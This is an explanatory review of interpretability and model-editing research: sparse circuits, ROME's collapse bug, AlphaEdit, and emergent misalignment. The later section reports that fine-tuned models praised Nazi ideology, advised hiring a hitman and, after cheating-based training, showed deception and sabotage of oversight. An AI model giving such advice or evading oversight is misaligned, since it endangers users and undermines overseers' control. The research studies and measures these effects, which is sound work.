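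For the same capability, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that such models will probably never be as capable as the best dense ones.

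They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, training the sparse model alongside learned translators between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

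Removing weights after training doesn't seem to give the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on an image classifier, DeiT-B. Pruning 70% of its weights enlarged the circuits for individual image classes by 1.5 or 3.8 percentage points of the network's nodes, depending on the pruning method. Ablating random nodes also reduced accuracy more in the pruned models than in the unpruned one.

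### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A search for the smallest sufficient circuit may not find the mechanism that the intact model uses. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads can largely take over the name movers' role, so a search that froze the name movers might return a circuit built on the backups. That circuit would do the task, but the intact model normally relies on the name movers instead.

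*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduced the main results of Gao and colleagues and presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. If a component is truly irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not hurt performance on that task. Their early circuits did much worse on this test than when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. The reverse test, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, can show that the circuit contains something the model needs, but not that the circuit is the whole mechanism.

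The concern also applies to cross-layer transcoders, which researchers train to stand in for a network's feed-forward layers when tracing circuits in large dense models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation matches the model's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

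### Experts that every task depends on

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to only a few "expert" sub-networks. These models appear to offer separate parts without requiring huge amounts of compute. From the name, an engineer might expect the experts to be specialists, so that deleting a few would harm performance on only a few subjects.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that pruning just three of the 6,144 experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. Pruning DeepSeek-R1's "super experts" also made it repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. The same experts were critical whether the input was encyclopedia text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code, and further training after pretraining did not change which experts were critical.

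These experts produce the same kind of huge activation as the super weight in Llama-7B. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, pruning them destroys the pattern in which attention heads direct spare attention to a few fixed tokens. The router divides each token's computation among experts, but all the experts write to one residual stream, and attention heads in later layers depend on the output of a few of them. Using only some of a network's parts for each token therefore does not make the connections between those parts sparse.

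### Whether the rest of the network can be ignored

A successful circuit test is evidence only that, on the tested inputs, the circuit's components can do the task while the others are held at their average values. Even for the best-studied circuit, this doesn't establish that an engineer who cares only about that task can ignore the other components.

The model may still depend on the frozen components. Mean ablation holds each component at its average output, so a component that only supplies a constant would look irrelevant, even though deleting it could break the model.

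A good score also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues achieved 87% of the full model's logit gap, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit without any backup heads came within 0.1, so the less complete circuit scored better. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. Their performance stayed similar when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst sets found some where the logit gaps differed by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original gap.

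The model can behave in ways that the circuit analysis didn't cover on other inputs. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too. In one example, they put "Mary had a good day" between a sentence about going to the store and one about John giving some milk. With these additions, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Knowing the circuit helped them find this weakness, but they could not fully explain what the heads did on the new sentences.

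Gao and colleagues had a clearer success. One of their sparse models determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Researchers can therefore use a circuit to correctly predict how an unmodified network will respond to new inputs.

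Changing the rest of the network is riskier. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and kept all 26 heads of the name circuit. The name movers' contributions changed sign, so they favoured the wrong name. The model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Perplexity did not reveal how badly this task had suffered. It was 74.6, compared with 140.1 for a version that had lost randomly chosen heads, so an engineer relying on perplexity would have judged the model with the reversed circuit less damaged.

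## Editing one fact in GPT-J

Facts in a language model go out of date, and retraining the model to correct one is expensive. In knowledge editing, engineers try to replace a single fact by changing a small part of the model's weights, without changing its other behaviour. This relies on modular reasoning, because it treats a fact as a part that they can swap.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method for editing a single fact in a language model. They tried it on models including GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Researchers later found that a single ROME edit could ruin GPT-J, mostly because of a programming error. Edits made without the error do less damage, but they often fail to change facts that depend on the edited one, and their side effects build up as more edits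 are made.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and restored its internal states one at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward blocks.

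ROME therefore edits the down-projection matrix of one feed-forward block, the same kind of matrix that holds Llama-7B's super weight. In GPT-J it edits layer 6 by default, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the layers where this kind of tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing works.

Call the matrix W. Its input at the subject's last token is the key, k, and its output is the value, Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. To make the key k\* return a new value v\*, ROME replaces W with

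Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by the inverse of C shifts the change towards directions that are rare among ordinary keys. The change is a column times a row, which is a matrix of rank one, so it can move the output only along a single line, whatever the input. The denominator is a number that sets the size of the change. When Ŵ multiplies k\*, the denominator cancels and the result is Wk\* + v\* − Wk\* = v\*.

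The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Every other key receives a fraction of the same change, depending on how much it overlaps with k\*. The fraction is zero only if there is no overlap, and some keys must overlap in a layer that stores many more facts than it has dimensions.

ROME finds k\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts placed in front of the subject. It finds v\* by searching for an output that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".

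Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements, inserting one at a time. In 2,000 trials on GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects where the old answer was still correct, it was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing, so the edits seemed to affect little beyond the intended fact.

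### A single edit that ruined the model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to edit GPT-J with each CounterFact statement separately, starting from the original model each time, and measured perplexity after each edit. Perplexity rose above 1,000 in 85 cases, about 0.4% of the total. One of these edits changed the completion of "Canada is a part of the" from "NATO" to "FIFA", and another changed the network of the television series *Revolution* from NBC to HBO. After the worst edit, GPT-J's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, and its LAMBADA score fell from 61.4% to zero.

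Earlier evaluations missed this partly because they reported averages, which a few ruined models barely change. The usual locality test, which checks whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, was also unreliable. One edit to GPT-2 XL passed the test even though perplexity had risen to 6,275, while another failed with perplexity unchanged from the unedited model's 68.

The same group traced the cause in a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They split ROME's update into its numerator and denominator and compared the collapse cases with 1,000 normal ones.

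| Average for GPT-J | Normal cases | Collapse cases |
|---|---|---|
| Size of numerator | 88.69 | 140.27 |
| Denominator | 12.78 | 0.04 |
| First row divided by second | 6.9 | 3,507 |

The last row implies that the update was roughly 500 times larger in the collapse cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from the denominator. The figure of 500 is an estimate because it divides one average by another, and the rounding of 0.04 alone allows anything from about 450 to 580.

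The formula uses the same key, k\*, everywhere, but the official code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some places and the key of the bare subject, without a prefix, in others. The denominator therefore multiplied C⁻¹ times the prefixed key by the bare key. If the two keys were the same, this product would be a kind of squared length, near zero only if the key itself was tiny. Because they differed, it could also be near zero when they pointed in sufficiently different directions. The faulty denominator still cancels for the bare key, so the layer could make the intended change for the subject while changing its output for other tokens hundreds of times too much.

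For most subjects the two keys were similar and the error did no harm. In GPT-J's collapse cases, nearly all the subjects were single tokens at the start of the prompt. The model's internal state for a first token is very different from its state for later tokens. GPT-2 XL had the same problem, and when Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompts that caused its collapse, the subjects' keys became normal. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B did not collapse because their software places a special marker before the text, so the subject is never first. Both models collapsed when the marker was removed.

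Llama 2 7B has the same marker but still collapsed in 21 cases, where the subject ended in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang and colleagues did not explain why. Llama 2's huge activations also appear mainly on first tokens and delimiters such as full stops, so the collapses and the activations may share a cause, but this is a guess.

### What the repair cost

Using the prefixed key throughout prevented the collapse. GPT-J's perplexity was 49 before editing. In the worst case, editing had raised it to about 25,900, but with this change the highest perplexity was about 52.

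However, only 30.6% of edits in GPT-J now succeeded on these prompts, compared with a usual rate above 90%. The repaired method stored the new fact under the prefixed key, but the test questions began with the bare subject, which produced a different key. Adding a random prefix to the questions too raised success to 100%. This remedy is awkward because anyone using the edited model would have to add such a prefix, and even then only 32.9% of reworded questions got the new answer.

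The collapse is weaker evidence of entanglement than it first appears. An edit of the proper size to the same fact leaves perplexity almost unchanged, so the collapse does not show that GPT-J's ability to write English depends on what it has stored about Canada and NATO. The edit that caused the collapse was hundreds of times too large, and a change that oversized would probably break most programs.

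The GPT-J case shows how a hidden dependence can let a small mistake ruin a model. The code worked only if a subject had nearly the same key wherever it appeared in a text. That condition did not appear in any interface, and it held in more than 99% of the cases, so an engineer who checked 100 random edits would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no collapse. Once researchers looked at the intermediate numbers, they could easily explain and prevent the failure.

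### Implied facts that stay the same

A correctly computed edit can also change too little. An edit that moves Lionel Messi to Inter Miami should also change the league he plays in and probably the country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such implied changes ripple effects.

Cohen and colleagues wrote six kinds of test. Four cover logical consequences (if A becomes B's sibling, B becomes A's), two ways of chaining the edited fact with another one, and other names for the same subject. The other two check that the edit preserves other correct answers to the same question, such as a person's existing siblings, and unrelated facts about the subject. They counted only edits that had taken effect and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, existing editing methods averaged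 between 38% and 66% accuracy.

ROME's score on logical consequences in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts follow from each edit. In a sample of ROME's failures on Llama-7B, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

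Such failures are likely because ROME's formula stores the new value under one subject's key, and a question that starts from a different subject uses a different key. Meng and colleagues had noted that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle first need two separate edits.

An editing method has to change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else, so locality is not enough as a goal. Nobody can list all of those changes for a large model. Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by 29 points on Llama-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights.

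### A guarantee for a chosen set of keys

Small side effects add up when engineers make many edits to the same model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reports that 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity only from 37.25 to 37.5. The damage is clear after thousands of edits. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to GPT-J with several methods, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, and their own method, AlphaEdit.

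| GPT-J after 2,000 edits | New answer preferred (%) | Same, reworded prompt (%) | Similar subjects still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| ROME | 57.50 | 54.20 | 52.05 |
| MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. After the ROME edits, GPT-J had nearly lost both the new facts and the old ones.

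AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that a chosen set of keys does not use. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect and V₀ = WK₀ their present outputs. The method constructs a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, and it multiplies every proposed change Δ by P before adding it to the weights. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀)

= WK₀ + 0 = V₀.

The layer's output for the protected keys stays the same however large Δ is. This is called null-space editing, after the mathematical term for the set of unused directions.

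The guarantee covers only keys in K₀, and protecting some keys can make the edit change the outputs for others more. Suppose keys have three dimensions and an engineer wants to change the output for (0.6, 0, 0.8) while protecting (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The edit can then use only the third dimension. The table gives the share of the intended change that each key receives, with C set to the identity matrix for ROME.

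| Key | ROME | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8), edited | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 0), protected | 60% | 0% |
| (0, 1, 0), protected | 0% | 0% |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8), not protected | 64% | 100% |

The null-space edit has to make the whole change through the third dimension, so the unprotected key receives all of it instead of 64%.

Fang and colleagues took their protected keys from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. Because there are many more keys than the layer has dimensions, the keys will normally have at least a small component in every direction, leaving no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how large the sampled keys' components are in that direction, is at most 0.01, so PK₀ is only close to zero.

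The guarantee also covers only one layer's response to given inputs, not the model's answer. Even when a question is about a protected fact, the edit can change the layer's output at any token with an unprotected key, and later layers can carry that change into the answer. The score for similar subjects fell from 83.11% to 75.48% in GPT-J and from 89.48% to 67.88% in Llama 3 8B, which is consistent with these limits.

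### Tests on newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, where the new answer was more probable than the old one less than half the time. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change to the weights produces a proportional change in the stream.

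After 5,000 edits, the success rate had dropped to about 49% in all four models tested with that many edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The researchers suggest that the null space may fill up as edits accumulate. But GPT-J's success rate recovered from 48% to 98% between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain that way and may be due to a fault in the evaluation. The researchers also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were good, and could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

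*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether edited models have learned new facts or only a link between two words. For example, the researchers edited Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one set of such edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B produced the new answer for 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. Their claim that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because the figure for negated prompts was only 4.2% on another dataset. Unedited language models also sometimes ignore "not". Their second test provides stronger evidence. After AlphaEdit edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 86% of the time, but when asked whether the new statement was true or false, it was right only 31.2% of the time. That is below chance,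 so it usually still called the new statement false.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let edited models write full answers and had another language model judge them. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% on the edited facts, 8.4% on unrelated questions and 8.6% on questions that required reasoning from the new fact. Unedited models can also do badly on the unrelated questions, so the 8.4% makes the damage from editing look worse than it is. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.5% on them before editing, 8% after a long series of AlphaEdit edits and zero after editing with ROME.

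Ren and colleagues argue that edits spread because a model's activations vary greatly in some directions and barely in others. A disturbance that is negligible where activations vary greatly can far exceed the normal signal where they barely vary. Their measure of this distortion closely tracked the loss of locality for ROME (rank correlation −0.91), tracked it less closely for MEMIT (−0.73), and did not track it for AlphaEdit (0.03). The theory therefore does not explain the failures of AlphaEdit, which was designed to prevent such damage.

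Improving locality seems to make edits carry over less well to reworded questions. *ALOE* (2026) tested editors on streams of up to 1,301 edits and found that AlphaEdit's locality fell to between 0.33 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 means no unwanted change. The paper's new editor kept locality at 0.98 or higher on three models, including Qwen3-8B, but its edits carried over to reworded questions only 22% to 47% of the time.

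Ren and colleagues got their best results from SCR, which keeps new facts in a separate text store and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. With SCR, the DeepSeek-trained model answered 90% of the edited questions correctly, and its score on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5%. It answered only 45% correctly when the questions required reasoning from the new fact. SCR also makes each answer slower, because the model has to search the store and read a longer prompt.

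## Training GPT-4o to write insecure code

An engineer who fine-tunes a chatbot for one job usually expects it to behave much as before on everything else. Fine-tuning can change any of the weights, but if all the training examples concern one subject, it seems reasonable to test the model only on that subject.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

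### From insecure code to harmful advice

The training set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that had a security vulnerability. One answer copied a file as requested but also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy. The answers were only code, without comments or warnings, and the requests did not mention security. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning, but afterward it did so in more than 80% of its answers to coding tasks kept out of the training set.

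Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and was still reasonably coherent. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The fine-tuned model's answers included suggestions that a bored user try expired medicines and that someone fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models gave hardly any.

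These rates depend heavily on the questions. The researchers had selected the eight main ones, and on 48 others that they had registered in advance, the rate was only 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee for *Nature* objected that other models scored about 3% or less on the registered questions. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect matters less than its existence. That is a fair defense of the discovery, but the 20% figure is still a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

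### What the controls rule out

Models trained to answer the same kind of request with secure code did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor training on code explains the effect.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These jailbroken models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet offered harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. If they had lost refusal, they would have behaved more like the jailbroken models. This is the best answer to the referee's main objection, that the result is unsurprising. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so the referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could easily switch refusal off everywhere.

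In a third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content. The referee suggested a simpler explanation, that the classroom wording acts as a strong contextual cue and the model infers nothing about motives.

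A later experiment partly supports the referee. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the openly requested insecure code. It gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers wrapped the questions in a similar classroom request. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. So in GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation tied some of the misbehaviour to a particular context instead of preventing it. In GPT-4o the effect was much weaker, with a rate of 0.3%.

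### Number sequences and answer format

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so Betley and colleagues also tested whether less meaningful data would have the same effect. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They collected 14,927 examples, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were common. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone.

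The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question required an answer formatted like the training data. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in any format.

Answer format affected the insecure-code models too. All of them gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer as a Python string. Some of these models had seemed unaffected when asked plain questions, so a test using only plain questions would have missed the problem.

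### Training dynamics and base models

Betley and colleagues looked for a point in training when a model had learned its task but had not yet become misaligned, so that engineers could stop there. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code already differed in their coding before step 40, and began to differ in their tendency to give misaligned answers after about step 40. The models trained on insecure code kept improving at their task as their misalignment grew, so stopping early would also have cut short the learning. Further passes through the data did not make the misalignment worse.

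They also fine-tuned the base version of this model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or act as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while the one trained on secure code did not. This suggests that the effect does not require earlier safety training.

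On its own, that evidence is rather weak, because the setting closely resembles the training data. A line of code that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides better evidence. In that study, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

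They also found the effect outside code. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance caused it, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, had the same effect when wrong answers scored well. A score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was strengthening something already in the model. One model rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. However, training on cheating in real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

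### Why the change spreads

There are several explanations, and they are partly compatible.

According to the persona account, a language model learns from its pretraining text what different kinds of authors tend to write. Someone who gives insecure code to a trusting beginner is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. Training on such code therefore strengthens the model's representation of an untrustworthy author, which affects its answers on every subject.

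Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

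Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona may come from these stories, but fine-tuning on their subject matter alone is not enough to elicit it.

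Human writing can cause broad misalignment when it takes the form of answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions and answers from an internet forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. The persona account doesn't easily explain the second result, since good chemistry answers are hardly evidence of a bad character. Some of the measured change may be a general weakening of earlier safety training.

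Another explanation is that models learn to be harmful in general much more easily than they learn to be harmful on only one subject, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues found. According to Zhang and colleagues, that finding was based on measures of efficiency and stability.

A toy model shows why training might favour the general solution. Let a model's tendency to cause harm be

harm = a + bt,

where t is 1 for coding questions and 0 for all others, and both a and b start at zero. Suppose the training examples are all coding questions, with a target of 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit them perfectly. Training changes both numbers equally, because they contribute equally to the error, and it stops at a = b = 1/2. The model now has a harm score of 1/2 on subjects that it never saw in training. The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, fits just as well, but it is further from the starting point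 and no example favours it. If t can take values between 0 and 1 for questions that partly resemble code, the toy model also reproduces the effect of answer format.

The toy model suggests that the training procedure alone will rarely find the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule of step sizes while training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, looking for runs that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest difference in alignment between such runs was only about four points out of 100. They tested one model and one dataset, and other training methods might still do better.

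A third account is about where the change happens inside the network. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful subjects acquire similar misalignment directions in their activations. This is compatible with the other accounts, because a shared direction could represent a bad persona and could also make the general solution easy to reach.

### The persona subspace

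If fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, researchers should be able to find it before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for it in July 2026 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in activations over its words had to come from the description of the speaker.

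Nadaf repeated this for many pairs of prompts and, for each of four subjects, kept the four directions that best captured the differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average. Two random sets of four directions would overlap by about 0.0008, because the model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The four subjects therefore share much of what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

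To test whether this subspace causes the misalignment, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and h is the residual stream at one of the chosen layers, the operation is

h → h − UUᵀh.

Nadaf also added the subspace to the activations of a model that had never undergone harmful fine-tuning. In a separate test, a filter removed the subspace from the gradient rather than from the activations. The gradient sets the direction of each change to the weights.

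| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Subspace added to the untouched model | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Subspace removed from the gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size during fine-tuning left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, and adding a random direction to the untouched model caused no misalignment. The rate rose steadily with the amount of the persona subspace added, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

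It may seem strange that the gradient filter did nothing. The filter limits the change to each weight matrix, ΔW, so that UᵀΔW = 0, which means that the change itself can't write into the subspace. But if changes in earlier layers turn the matrix's input from x into x′, the part of its output that lies in the subspace is

Uᵀ(W + ΔW)x′ = UᵀWx′.

This can differ from UᵀWx because the old weights still write into the subspace and now receive a different input. Blocking every matrix from learning to write there therefore doesn't keep the activations there unchanged. The experiment did not establish that the misalignment arose this way, but the arithmetic shows why restricting each matrix separately need not restrict the network as a whole.

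The model that produced the 0.0% result also failed to learn the bad advice in its training set. Its score for following that training fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf could not tell whether the projection had removed a specific tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. The score is hard to interpret because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so anything that made the answers look better aligned would have lowered it. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities.

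Removing the subspace from a model that had already finished harmful fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so misalignment also reaches the output by other routes. All of these results come from one model of moderate size.

Nadaf argues that the results favour the persona account, but the evidence about intent is mixed. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code when it was openly requested, but a step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After full training, the models given the openly requested code were, if anything, more misaligned (4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those given the code without the request). The experiments that added and removed activations are much stronger evidence that a persona-like structure is involved than that the model reaches it by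 inferring intent.

### Attention heads that several fine-tunes share

Models can use different components to produce the same direction in their activations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misaligned direction.

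Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, even one head would appear in all three less than once in a thousand tries. To see whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
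|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When one model's three shared heads were replaced with another's, the replacements had between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, measured on fixed texts.

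These results do not show that the five heads contain the misalignment, because a head's output depends on everything before it, and a shared head may only pass on changes made elsewhere. Between 11% and 23% of answers remained misaligned after the replacement, and the test used only nine prompts. All three models also started from the same original model, so the match is weak evidence that the same kind of head would matter in a different one.

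### Whether few directions make the problem easier

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case of a local change with global effects, since it touches subjects as different as medicine, history and relationships. But these effects may all come from changes along one or a few directions in the model, rather than from thousands of separate changes. That would make it more tractable than the diffuse damage from thousands of factual edits, where Ren and colleagues' measure of distortion could not account for AlphaEdit's failures.

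Some evidence suggests that misalignment can be detected from a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues could separate their misaligned models from the aligned ones by the activity of the most relevant features on a single prompt. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before the ordinary test questions did. An engineer could therefore monitor a few internal quantities instead of testing the model on every subject.

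Features and directions that can cause misalignment have been less reliable for removing or preventing it. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it after fine-tuning on different subjects. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller model, in which steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training had compensated for the steering.

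### Predicting the spread before training

Knowing which training sets are dangerous before using them would be even more useful. Zhang and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using the original model's activations on each question to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. But fitting the predictor required scores from the fine-tuned model on other questions, so the method can extend a test to new questions but can't predict the effects of a new dataset before a model is trained on it.

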